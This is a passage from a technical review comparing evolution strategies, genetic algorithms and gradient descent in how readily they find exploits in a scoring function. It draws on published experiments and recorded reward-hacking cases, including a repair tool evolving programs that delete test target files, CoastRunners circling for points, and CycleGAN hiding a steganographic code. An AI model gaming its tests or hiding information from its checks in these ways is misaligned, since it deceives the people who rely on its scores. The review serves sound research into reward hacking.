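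The proof covers one lineage, small mutations and a loss that always gives the same network the same value. The paper explicitly excludes populations whose members exchange information and mutations that change a network's structure. Even within these limits, evolution matches noisy gradient descent. Under the strict rule, each step of the 7,489-weight network contains about 61σ of random movement and 0.4σ of directed movement. The network still learns because the directed movement adds up over many steps while the random movement largely cancels. But if the loss has one valley for an honest solution and another for an exploit, the noise can send some runs into each, and the evolved weights averaged across runs might lie in neither. Plain gradient descent from the same start would always end in the same valley.

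### How many evaluations the agreement takes

The theorems about evolution strategies (ES) describe large populations, and the populations used in practice may be far too small for them to apply. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured how closely the ES estimate matched the true gradient on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Unlike most reinforcement-learning tasks, digit recognition has an exact gradient to compare with. Their network had 3,274,634 parameters, and they set σ to 0.002. At every step they calculated both gradients on the same 50 images.

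With 10,000 perturbations per step, the correlation between the two averaged 3.9%. That was enough for the ES to learn the task fairly well, reaching 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 steps, against 98.69% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step. For comparison, the true gradients on two different batches of images correlated at only 39%.

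Zhang and colleagues then replaced the ES with SGD plus enough random noise to bring the correlation down to the same level. The two learning curves were almost identical, including their small fluctuations, so those fluctuations came from the choice of images, which affected both methods in the same way. This is about the best evidence available that an ES with a small σ and SGD react alike to the chance features of a particular scoring set. It comes from a smooth loss, though, so it may not apply to a set of software tests, which is far from smooth.

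The noisy version took little enough compute to run for 40,000 steps. It reached 98.39% at a correlation of 4% and 98.99% at a correlation of 20%, nearly matching the 99.11% of plain SGD. An actual ES needed about 274,000 perturbations per step to achieve a correlation of 20%.

A simple formula explains most of these numbers. If the score were exactly linear across the perturbations, and the update subtracted its average, n perturbations of d parameters would give a correlation of about

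√( n / (n + d) ),

which is 5.5% for 10,000 perturbations and 28% for 274,000. The measured values are both about 70% of that. For the 30 perturbations and eight billion parameters in the largest language-model experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the formula gives 0.006%. A single update there has almost nothing in common with the gradient step, even if the average of very many updates would.

### Does the choice of shortcut depend on the network or on the search?

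Besides the direction of each step, the network itself could make some solutions much easier to reach than others, whatever the search method. This matters most for shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on its training examples but depends on an incidental feature. If the cows in the training photographs always stand on grass and the camels always stand on sand, a classifier that uses only the colour of the ground will label every photograph correctly but mislabel a cow on a beach.

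If the fitness function is accuracy on such photographs, the ground-colour rule is an exploit, since it gets a perfect score without recognising an animal. Unlike an overfitted rule, it also works on new photographs taken in the same places. A rule that recognises the animal would get the same score, so something other than the score must determine which rule the network ends up with.

One way to isolate the network's contribution is to remove the search. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a procedure they call guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random, without gradients or inheritance, until the network classifies every training example correctly. They applied it to LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 parameters, on tasks with two classes and between 2 and 32 training images. Fitting the training images did not guarantee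 good test results, since the same network could fit them all and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the randomly chosen networks classified new images about as well as networks trained by SGD.

Chiang and colleagues' explanation, which they call the volume hypothesis, is that among weight settings that fit the data, those that also work on new data take up far more of the space of possible weights. They also tried two search methods that can handle more images. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random points near the best solution so far, which is close to evolution with one parent. Both generalised about as well as SGD.

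Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights, and noted that SGD would otherwise look much better. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed the match between SGD and guess and check to SGD's initial weights, which the original experiment drew uniformly between −1 and 1. With weights that large, the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network fits the training images, so the gradients vanish and SGD in effect stops early. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein got an average test accuracy of 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check with those weights. With a standard initialisation, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed. When they started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, it improved almost all of them.

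They also found that making the network wider helped SGD but had little effect on random selection, so that benefit comes from the search. Making it deeper hurt random selection and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, which they attribute to the network. These experiments have to be tiny because the number of guesses that random selection needs grows exponentially with the number of training images. A rule that guesses labels at random fits 16 images with a probability of 1 in 65,536 and 32 images with a probability of 1 in 4.3 billion. Networks do better than that, but the growth is still exponential.

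In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues calculated what random selection would do instead of carrying it out, which let them use 10,000 training images. The main task was to classify images of digits as odd or even. They trained a network with SGD a million times, each time until it made no errors on the training set, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. For random selection, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a randomly drawn network if the network is infinitely wide.

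The two distributions were nearly the same. Labellings found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random selections, and a few dozen labellings made up 90% of the total for each method. SGD had a slightly higher average error, at 1.88% compared with 1.61% for random selection. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network generalises well mainly because it is biased towards simple functions, and that the optimiser has a second-order effect. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation needs infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

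Later theory supports both sides, depending on the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of neural network that reconstructs a matrix from incomplete measurements. It proves that guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. In very wide networks, the matrix entries behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Gradient descent provably succeeds in some of the same cases.

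Guess and check improves with more layers until it is almost perfect, because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, and the true matrix also has rank one. If the true matrix had a higher rank, the same tendency would presumably produce wrong answers.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more general result for networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data. Then a random choice among the larger networks, of width W and depth D, that fit n examples has an error rate of at most about

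w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The reason is that a small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, so simple explanations take up most of the room. *Neural Redshift* also puts the weight on the network. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result of Chiang and colleagues survives a change of loss function, but disappears with an architecture that lacks the usual preference for simple functions.

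A preference for simplicity can also favour shortcuts. If telling grass from sand takes a smaller network than telling cows from camels, the reasoning of Madhow and Wang suggests that random selection would usually pick the ground-colour rule. Their theorem guarantees correct answers only on data like the training data, and both rules give correct answers there. None of these experiments planted a shortcut to test which method would learn it. The 100 test images of Mingard and colleagues came from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut and the intended rule could have labelled all of them alike. The evidence that evolution and gradient descent learn the same shortcuts is therefore indirect. It seems likely that the solution depends heavily on the network, but Peleg and Hein found a gap of 13.5 percentage points, which is too large to treat the search method as unimportant.

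Evolution also differs from guess and check because a child starts from its parent's weights rather than a fresh draw. Whitelam and colleagues show that their mutation rule, at a finite β, eventually visits each weight setting with a probability proportional to e^(−βU), where U is the loss. Settings with the same loss are then equally likely, so among them the chance of finding a type of solution is proportional to the volume of weight space it occupies, as in the volume hypothesis. A short run with small mutations should therefore resemble noisy gradient descent, while an extremely long run should resemble guess and check.

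### Differences that remain

Large mutations are the most direct way for evolution to depart from gradient descent. They can carry a child across a region of poor scores that small steps would have to pass through, and in an ES they make J a different objective from f. But evolutionary runs don't always use large mutations. In the humanoid experiment, the GA needed a σ of 0.00224, about a ninth of the ES's, because larger mutations too rarely preserved the parent's abilities.

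Elitism alone does not stop evolution from following the gradient. The strict version of Whitelam's rule is elitist, since it never replaces a network with a worse one, and it still follows the gradient when mutations are small. Elitism matters more when mutations are large or the score is noisy. It preserves a lucky large jump that averaging over the population would have diluted. If the score is noisy, it can also keep a network that scored well only by luck, unless the algorithm scores it again.

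Recombination produces large changes even when σ is tiny. If a child takes each parameter from one of two parents at random, its distance from each parent is about 0.7 times the distance between the parents. Theorems that assume small mutations don't cover a jump of that size. The child could combine two halves of an exploit that don't raise fitness separately, or lose an exploit that depends on many parameters working together.

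A genetic algorithm with a diverse population can hold an intended solution and an exploit at the same time, in separate networks. Each lineage develops without disturbing the others until selection removes it, but more lineages also mean more chances that one of them finds the exploit. If the centre of an evolution strategy lies between two good solutions, the perturbations may pull it toward both. A policy gradient method can mix both behaviours, but only within one network, where training one can change the other.

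The estimates also differ in their noise, which in an ES depends on the number of perturbations relative to the number of parameters, and in a policy gradient on how many actions the policy samples and how much their rewards vary. This noise isn't biased toward exploits, but it makes runs from the same start reach different solutions. So if a single run of one method finds an exploit and a single run of the other doesn't, that is very weak evidence about which method is more prone to exploits.

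## Which kinds of flaw can each method reach?

A search can exploit a flaw only if it comes across one, so it matters where the exploit lies among the other candidates as well as how much it scores. Five positions are worth separating:

- behind a gap, where every candidate part of the way to the exploit scores worse than the current best
- on a narrow ridge, where the score climbs all the way to the exploit but drops after any small step to the side
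- on an isolated spike, a tiny high-scoring region with low scores all around it
- across a jump, where the score stays level and then changes all at once, as when a checker tests whether a number exceeds a threshold
- along a coordinated direction, where thousands of parameters each have to change slightly in a particular pattern

One exploit can fit several of these descriptions, and how far it is from the current candidates depends on how the designer encodes them. For example, a single mutation may make a robot fall over if one parameter sets how far it leans forward, but the same fall may need a coordinated change to many weights if the lean depends on ten thousand of them.

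### Gaps, ridges and small peaks

Lehman and colleagues built five two-parameter landscapes so that they could draw the path of every search. On each, they compared an evolution strategy (ES) with plain gradient ascent, which estimated slopes from tiny finite differences.

| Landscape | ES with a large σ | ES with a smaller σ | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Gap: a strip of zero scores, then higher ground | crosses (σ = 0.18) | does not cross | does not cross |
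| Gradient Cliff: the same edge with nothing beyond it | stays on the high ground | stays on the high ground | stays on the high ground |
| Fleeting Peaks: small peaks on the way to a large one | passes them all (σ = 0.16) | hops between peaks but sticks on the last small one (0.048), or sticks on the first (0.002) | sticks on a small peak |
| Narrowing Path: a rising path that gets thinner | stalls (σ = 0.12) | gets further as σ falls | reaches the end |
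| Donut: a hill whose top is a hole with a score of zero | centre settles in the hole (σ = 0.16) | avoids the hole (0.04) or sits on its edge (0.002) | sits on the edge of the hole |

These landscapes have no separate intended objective, so any of the high points could stand for an exploit. If the exploit is the higher ground beyond the Gradient Gap, the wide ES reaches it because some of its perturbations land there, score well and pull the centre across. At the Gradient Cliff no perturbation scores better, so the centre stays where it is. Gradient ascent can also cross the gap if its momentum, which keeps a search moving in the direction of its recent steps, is set to 0.8 or more. But momentum also carries it over the cliff, so it crosses regardless of what lies on the other side. Lehman and colleagues note that the population of a genetic algorithm (GA) could cross selectively, as the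 wide ES does.

The ranking is reversed on the Narrowing Path. Past a certain point, most of a wide ES's perturbations would fall off the sides, so its average score stops rising even though the score on the path keeps going up. Gradient ascent follows the path to the end, so it would be better at reaching solutions that depend on exact parameter values, whether they are exploits or legitimate.

The centre of an ES can behave quite differently from its perturbations. In the Donut, the perturbations land on the high ring around the hole and score well on average, while the network at the centre scores nothing. The centre can also do better than its perturbations. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier of 60,000 parameters with 16 perturbations per round. For most of the run, almost every perturbed copy did worse than the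 centre, yet the centre kept improving.

Their explanation relies on perturbations having nearly equal length in a high-dimensional space. If the score curves downwards in most directions, all the perturbations lose a similar amount, and the remaining differences in their scores still indicate which direction raises the score. A GA with elitism and mutations of that size would make no progress, since no child would score higher than the current best.

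This also means the Narrowing Path result does not apply to all ridges. On a ridge of constant width, smoothing lowers the score by the same proportion everywhere, so the smoothed objective still rises along the ridge. A ridge can stop an ES only if it gets narrower faster than it gets higher.

A GA does not always escape local optima in a large network, although Such and colleagues suggest that it can outperform gradient methods by jumping over them in parameter space. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze and was scored on its straight-line distance from the goal, which drew it into dead ends. To get out, it first had to move away from the goal. With networks of more than four million parameters, the GA got stuck in one of these dead ends and the ES did even worse. A policy gradient method and a method that learns the value of each action also failed,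 although they received a reward at every step.

Only a genetic algorithm that ignored the score and selected for new behaviour found the goal. If the goal had been an exploit, no search guided by the score would have reached it. The novelty-seeking algorithm would have reached it, but would not have selected it over any other new behaviour.

### How high must a spike be?

A spike in two dimensions is much easier to find than a spike in twenty. Take one with a Gaussian shape, a height of H and a width of w. An ES climbs the average score over noise of size σ, and this averaging lowers the peak by a factor of w/√(w² + σ²) for every direction in which the spike is narrow. With d such directions, the smoothed peak is

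H · ( w² / (w² + σ²) )^(d/2).

Directions in which the spike is very long don't count towards d, so d can be far smaller than the number of parameters. Suppose H is 100, w equals σ, and honest behaviour forms a hill of height 10 that is so broad that smoothing hardly lowers it. The table gives the spike's peak height after smoothing for several values of d. The last column gives, for a GA with the same σ, the share of children that still score above 10 when their parent is exactly at the top of the spike.

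| Narrow directions (d) | Smoothed peak | Children still above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 12.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 8.4% |
| 12 | 1.6 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.015% |

On the smoothed objective, the spike is higher than the hill up to d = 6 and lower from d = 7. Which is higher depends on σ as much as on the spike. If σ is only half of w, the spike's smoothed peak at d = 10 is 33, which is again higher than the hill.

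A GA with elitism doesn't average its children's fitness, so a single child that lands on the spike becomes the champion and stays. With d = 10, each child of a parent 3σ from the top, about the length of a typical mutation, has a 0.4% chance of landing where the spike is higher than the hill. Of a thousand such children, about four would land there, so in one generation the GA finds an exploit that barely affects the smoothed objective.

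Whether the exploit then spreads depends on the last column. If the top 5% reproduce, a spike with ten narrow directions barely passes the 5% threshold for spreading, and one with twelve narrow directions would survive only as the champion.

An ES that uses raw scores has trouble smoothing away very high spikes. A spike worth a million points, for example, would beat the hill up to d = 33. If the ES ranks the scores instead, as the one used by Salimans and colleagues does, the spike's height hardly matters once it exceeds the hill's.

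An ES also climbs locally, so it can get stuck on a smoothed spike that is lower than the hill. Suppose the spike is on the steepest part of a hill that is 10σ wide. With d = 10 narrow directions, the smoothed spike slopes down at up to 1.3/σ on its far side, while the hill slopes up at about 0.6/σ, which leaves a small peak. That peak disappears only at d = 13. Smoothing therefore protects against spikes with many narrow directions, but an ES that starts near a spike with seven to twelve might still end up on it.

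Because direct gradient ascent does no averaging, it climbs the spike to its full height of 100 if it starts close enough for the spike's slope to dominate. Farther away, the spike adds almost no slope, so the ascent follows the hill.

### Survival of the flattest

Elitism accounts for much of the difference between a GA and an ES here. A population that doesn't preserve its best individual can also lose a high, narrow peak, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest.

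According to quasispecies theory, a theory of evolution under frequent mutation, selection favours the cloud of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate, even if some other genotype replicates faster on its own. Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this with self-copying computer programs. They started 40 pairs of populations from 40 different ancestors and gave one population in each pair a mutation rate four times as high. When the replication rates within a pair clearly differed, they let the two compete. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, the slower but more robust organism always won once the mutation rate was high enough.

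A small calculation shows how a fourfold increase can reverse the outcome. Suppose that a fast organism makes 1.5 copies for every copy that a slow one makes, and that a mutation ruins the fast one with a probability of 0.9 and the slow one with a probability of 0.3. With an average of U mutations per copy, the numbers of intact copies are in the ratio

1.5 · e^(−0.9U) : e^(−0.3U).

The fast organism leads 1.20 to 0.93 at U = 0.25 and trails 0.61 to 0.74 at U = 1. The two are equal at U = 0.68. A fragile exploit competing with a robust honest solution would be in the same position as the fast organism.

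*Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* calls the mutation rate at such a changeover the critical mutation rate. Above it, a population can't stay on the higher peak but can stay on a flatter one. The critical rate also depends on population size. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a related trend in networks that copy themselves, where lethal mutations became less common during the experiment and neutral or slightly harmful ones became more common.

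How fragile an exploit is also depends on how solutions are encoded. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* finds that simulated organisms stay on a high, narrow fitness peak more easily when their genes interact less and each gene affects fewer traits. An engineer who makes a representation more modular to get better solutions may also make fragile exploits easier to keep.

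Lehman and colleagues say that evolutionary algorithms favour robust solutions when mutation rates are high and there is no elitism. In an elitist genetic algorithm, the best individual can be a fragile exploit while most of the rest of the population is robust.

### The humanoid test

Lehman and colleagues tested whether the preference for flat regions appears in a large network by training controllers for a simulated humanoid robot with an ES, a GA and TRPO, a policy gradient method. Each controller had two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 weights. They compared ten independently trained models per method, each with an average score of about 6,000, which they took to indicate a competent gait.

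The ES used a million complete episodes over 100 rounds, while the GA used 62.5 million episodes over 1,000 generations. TRPO used less simulation than either, at about 21.5 million steps.

The researchers first measured each model's score over 1,000 episodes. They then made 1,000 copies of each model, added Gaussian noise to all the weights, and averaged each copy's score over 100 episodes. A model's robustness is the median score of its noisy copies divided by its own score, so 0.5 means the typical copy scores half as much as the original.

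With noise of σ = 0.02, the size the ES had used in training, the ES models were significantly more robust than the others. TRPO came second and the GA last. Because the GA had trained with mutations of only 0.00224, the researchers also tested its models with noise of that size. TRPO's models were still significantly more robust, even with noise about nine times as large.

So random mutation during training was not enough to make the GA's networks robust. Truncation selection probably explains part of this. When only the top 5% reproduce, a lineage can continue even if mutation ruins most of its children. An ES instead maximises average fitness across perturbations, so every perturbation that ruins the network lowers that average.

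Some of the gaps in robustness score between methods could reflect differences in the size of the networks' weights. Noise of a fixed size disturbs a network with large weights less than one with small weights, and the score doesn't adjust for this. Salimans and colleagues shrink the weights slightly at each step of their ES to stop them from growing very large compared with the perturbations.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) provides separate evidence from a much simpler problem, an artificial test function. Zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates slopes from random perturbations much as an ES does, reduced the total curvature, tr H, over 100,000 iterations with each of three random seeds.

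These experiments don't measure exploitation. The humanoid test shows how quickly the score falls when the weights change, but not whether the controller earned the score in the intended way. Sims's falling creatures were probably a robust exploit, since a tall, rigid body still falls over if its proportions change a little. A gait that depends on precise balance is an intended solution but may be fragile. An ES could therefore settle on falling instead of walking, for the same reason that it stalls on the Narrowing Path. Its tendency to settle in flat regions reduces exploitation only in tasks where the exploits are more fragile than the intended solutions, and none of these experiments measured how common such tasks are.

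Robustness to changes in the weights may not carry over to changes in the environment. Lehman and colleagues suggest that it might, but leave the question for later work. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that their Atari players, trained with two kinds of ES, often coped badly with different starting conditions. One Breakout player averaged 106 points over 30 games, with a standard deviation of 158. This is weak evidence that robustness doesn't carry over, because they didn't test how the same players responded to noise in the weights.

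### Jumps in the score

At a jump between two flat levels, direct gradient ascent has no slope to follow, and the other methods can cross only if their noise reaches the far side. For an ES or a GA, the chance of crossing depends on the distance to the jump divided by σ. At a distance of 3σ, one perturbation in 740 crosses, so a GA with a thousand children has a 74% chance that at least one will cross, and elitism preserves a child that does. At 5σ, one perturbation in 3.5 million crosses.

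With the σ values from the humanoid test, 31% of the ES's perturbations cross a jump that lies 0.01 away in one parameter, compared with about four in a million of the GA's mutants. The GA can still reach the jump by drift. If the plateau is level and the mutations do no other harm, a lineage typically moves 0.01 in that parameter in about 20 generations.

An ES can drift too, if noise keeps the scores from being exactly equal. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, show that for an ES with standardised scores, movement on level ground is a random walk with an expected squared length of

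α²Td / N

after T rounds, where α is the step size, d the number of parameters and N the number of perturbations per round. The total can be very large in a large network, but it is spread over d directions. In any one direction the typical movement is α√(T/N), which comes to 1.8α for 100 rounds of 30 perturbations. An ES on a plateau therefore wanders a long way overall without getting far towards any particular exploit. Gradient descent without noise doesn't move at all.

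A policy gradient method explores by randomising individual actions, so it is less likely to find an exploit the longer the unusual behaviour has to last. If an exploit requires pressing one of two buttons 20 times in a row, and the policy chooses between them at random each time, the full sequence appears about once in a million attempts. A mutation that biases the network towards that button can produce the whole sequence in one attempt. Such and colleagues suggest that this consistency may be one reason genetic algorithms and evolution strategies succeed in games. The advantage shrinks if part of the sequence earns a reward, because the policy gradient can then learn the sequence in stages.

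In line with this account, Salimans and colleagues report that ES produced a wide variety of humanoid gaits, including walking sideways and backwards, which they say never appear with TRPO. They don't give counts, and an unusual gait isn't an exploit if the designer only wanted the robot to cover ground. Still, a method that produces more kinds of behaviour will probably find more kinds of exploit.

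Consistent behaviour can also limit exploration. In some Atari games, the perturbed networks of Salimans and colleagues tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the signals inside the network, which made it more sensitive to small changes in the image. The network's design, as well as σ, can therefore affect how easily an ES reaches an exploit.

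### Changes that need many parameters at once

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. Ignoring its sign, it averages about

√( 2 / (πd) )

for d parameters. The Atari players of Chrabaszcz and colleagues had about 1.7 million parameters, which gives 0.0006.

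A Gaussian perturbation of 1.7 million parameters has a length of about 1,300σ, so the 0.0006 of it that lies along the useful direction is still a movement of 0.8σ. The difficulty is that the rest of the movement is more than a thousand times as large and may damage the network in other ways. A gradient step of the same length could move the network all 1,300σ in the useful direction.

Averaging many perturbations brings an ES update closer to the gradient direction. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3.9% correlation for their ES, roughly 90 times the alignment of a single random direction in their network. Averaging within each step and over many steps also helps explain how language-model fine-tuning can work with populations of 30.

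Gradient descent has its largest advantage over a GA where the exploit needs a precise pattern across many numbers and every small step towards that pattern raises the score. A GA can also build up a coordinated change over many generations if each partial change raises the score. If a partial pattern doesn't raise the score, gradient methods don't help either, because there is no slope towards the full pattern.

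Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, describe an exploit of this kind. CycleGAN is a system that learns to translate between two types of image without matched examples. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns the map back into a photograph. The training loss has two main parts. Other networks judge whether the outputs look like real maps and photographs, and a cyclic consistency term penalises the difference

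‖G(F(x)) − x‖

between the reconstructed photograph and the original, with a matching term for maps. The designers hoped that this would make F put the content of the photograph into the visible features of the map.

The reconstructed photographs were more accurate than the maps should have allowed. A pattern of black dots on a white roof came back exactly, although the map showed only solid grey there. A map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so G could not have recovered such details from an ordinary map. Chu and colleagues raised the contrast of the generated maps and found a faint, fine-grained signal in areas that looked blank. F had encoded the photograph's details in this signal, and G used it to reconstruct them.

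They then added noise to the maps to find out how G decoded the signal. Noise with an amplitude of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly across the image did little harm, so most of the information was in fine detail rather than in the visible map.

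The code was also quite orderly. The researchers drew a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. The change to the map for a single tree extended far beyond the tree's position.

The link to gradient descent comes from another of their experiments. Starting from an arbitrary map, they used gradient descent on the pixels to make G produce a photograph of their choice, and the altered map looked the same as the original. This is an adversarial attack, a tiny change to an input that causes a large, chosen change in a network's output. Training F minimises a quantity very similar to the one minimised in this attack, so Chu and colleagues consider it nearly certain that training teaches F to make such attacks. As training went on, attacks needed smaller changes to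 the map, so G was becoming easier to attack.

A rough calculation shows why this suits gradient descent. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose each number changes by the same tiny amount, and each change moves the output by one unit, up or down depending on its sign. If every change has the right sign, the effects add up to 196,608 units. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of √196,608, or about 443 units. The coordinated pattern is about 443 times as effective and no easier to see. Gradient descent can get the right sign for every number from a single backward pass.

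Chu and colleagues did not try to evolve the same system. An evolutionary run would mutate the weights of F and G rather than the pixels, so the factor of 443 doesn't apply directly. Evolution would still have to find weights that let one network encode information in a form the other can decode. That seems much harder without gradients, though perhaps not impossible, since even a crude code would reduce the loss.

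The code is sensitive to noise, so one possible remedy is to add faint noise to each map during training before G receives it. Chu and colleagues propose adding an image channel in which F can store the missing information openly. The noise in an ES might also disrupt the code, but it acts on the weights and could leave the code intact if σ is small.

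## Do the recorded cases show that evolution exploits more?

Evolution's reputation for exploiting flaws comes mostly from anecdotes. The best-known source is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the collection by Lehman and colleagues that includes Sims's falling creatures. It first appeared in 2018, then in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The organisers requested stories through mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. From 90 submissions they chose 32 anecdotes and arranged them under 27 headings. Eleven of the headings concern badly specified fitness functions or software bugs. The other 16 cover valid solutions that surprised the experimenters, and parallels with biology such as the evolution of parasites among self-copying programs.

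### Exploits in evolutionary search

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and a program's fitness is the number of test cases it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

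In a third case, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the target files, and without them the scoring code gave every candidate full marks. This exploit spread without inheritance because all the candidates shared the same files. A policy gradient method that tested a batch of programs in one shared directory would have the same problem.

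In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineering researcher, evolved control software for the equipment that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They created forces too large for the computer to store, so the numbers overflowed to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

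The flaw probably explains the speed of Feldt's result better than evolution does. Any large enough force might have caused an overflow, so controllers that triggered it could have made up much of the search space. If one random controller in a hundred did so, best-of-n with 500 draws would find the exploit 99.3% of the time.

In other cases the exploit depended on the freedom to change a body. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, in a simulator that took larger time steps for creatures with few cells. Evolution reduced some bodies to a handful of cells, which made the time steps so large that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells out, which added energy and made the creatures vibrate quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping on contact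 with the ground, set a minimum body size and changed the calculation of the time step. A search that trained a controller for a fixed body could not have found this exploit, because it could not have removed cells.

Peter Krcah had a similar problem when breeding creatures to jump. He first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures, each a long pole with a few large blocks on top, scored almost ten times as high as before. At the start of a trial they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

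These cases show that evolution exploits flaws in a fitness function, and that fixing one flaw can leave another. None of them includes a gradient-based run on the same task.

### Similar exploits in reinforcement learning

*AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, is a sequel that covers the rest of machine learning. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, two of the organisers of the first collection, are co-authors. Only five of its 26 anecdotes rely on evolutionary search. Most of the others involve reinforcement learning, foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) or both. The collection also covers CycleGAN's hidden codes, which came from gradient descent. Dharna and colleagues conclude that surprising behaviour is common to complex learning systems, not peculiar to evolution.

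One recorded case involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which researchers at OpenAI trained a reinforcement-learning agent in 2016. Human players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after being hit, and it circled there indefinitely, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but the agent's average score was 20% higher than human players'.

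Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the course had had no lagoon or a different arrangement of targets. Neither kind of optimiser seems more likely to find the exploit. Each target adds to the score as soon as the boat hits it, so a policy gradient could learn the route one target at a time. A genetic algorithm would use only the total score, but boats that keep circling also get a higher total.

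The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. Its designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy quickly, so they rewarded damage to the enemy's hit points or shields. But the units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that recharge. The agents learned to damage the shields, wait for them to recharge, and damage them again. If an enemy has 50 shield points and 50 hit points, and each point of damage earns one point of reward, agents earn 100 points for killing it immediately and 600 for letting its shield recharge ten times first.

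In other experiments on the same battles, the reward gave no credit for damage during the battle. Rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to leave the area where the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well. Both exploits involved code that the researchers had added to the game, one in the reward and the other at the boundary of the battlefield. New code has had less testing, so its presence may be a better guide to where exploits occur than the choice of optimiser.

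Several exploits found by evolution have close counterparts in reinforcement learning. Some of the examples in the table come from *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list maintained by Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking.

| Exploit | In evolutionary search | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical overflow | aircraft brakes that apply enormous forces | a simulated cheetah, rewarded for speed, that spins until the numbers overflow |
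| Passing through solid objects | soft robots that sink into the floor | hide-and-seek players that push ramps out through the walls |
| Falling instead of walking | Sims's tall creatures | an agent that lengthens its own legs and falls forward onto the goal |
| Moving without using the feet | a six-legged robot that walks on its elbows | a humanoid that slides along on its hips |

The hide-and-seek players show that gradient descent can also find strange bugs in simulators. OpenAI researchers trained them with PPO, which uses gradient descent, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hiders removed the ramps by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle. Seekers found they could stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. In an early version without outer walls, hiders picked up a barrier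 and ran away with it forever.

The falling agent suggests that Sims's result came partly from letting evolution change the body, since an agent described as a reinforcement learner did the same when it could change its own body. But the list doesn't include the agent's algorithm, and a reinforcement learner that explores by adding noise to its parameters is nearly an evolution strategy.

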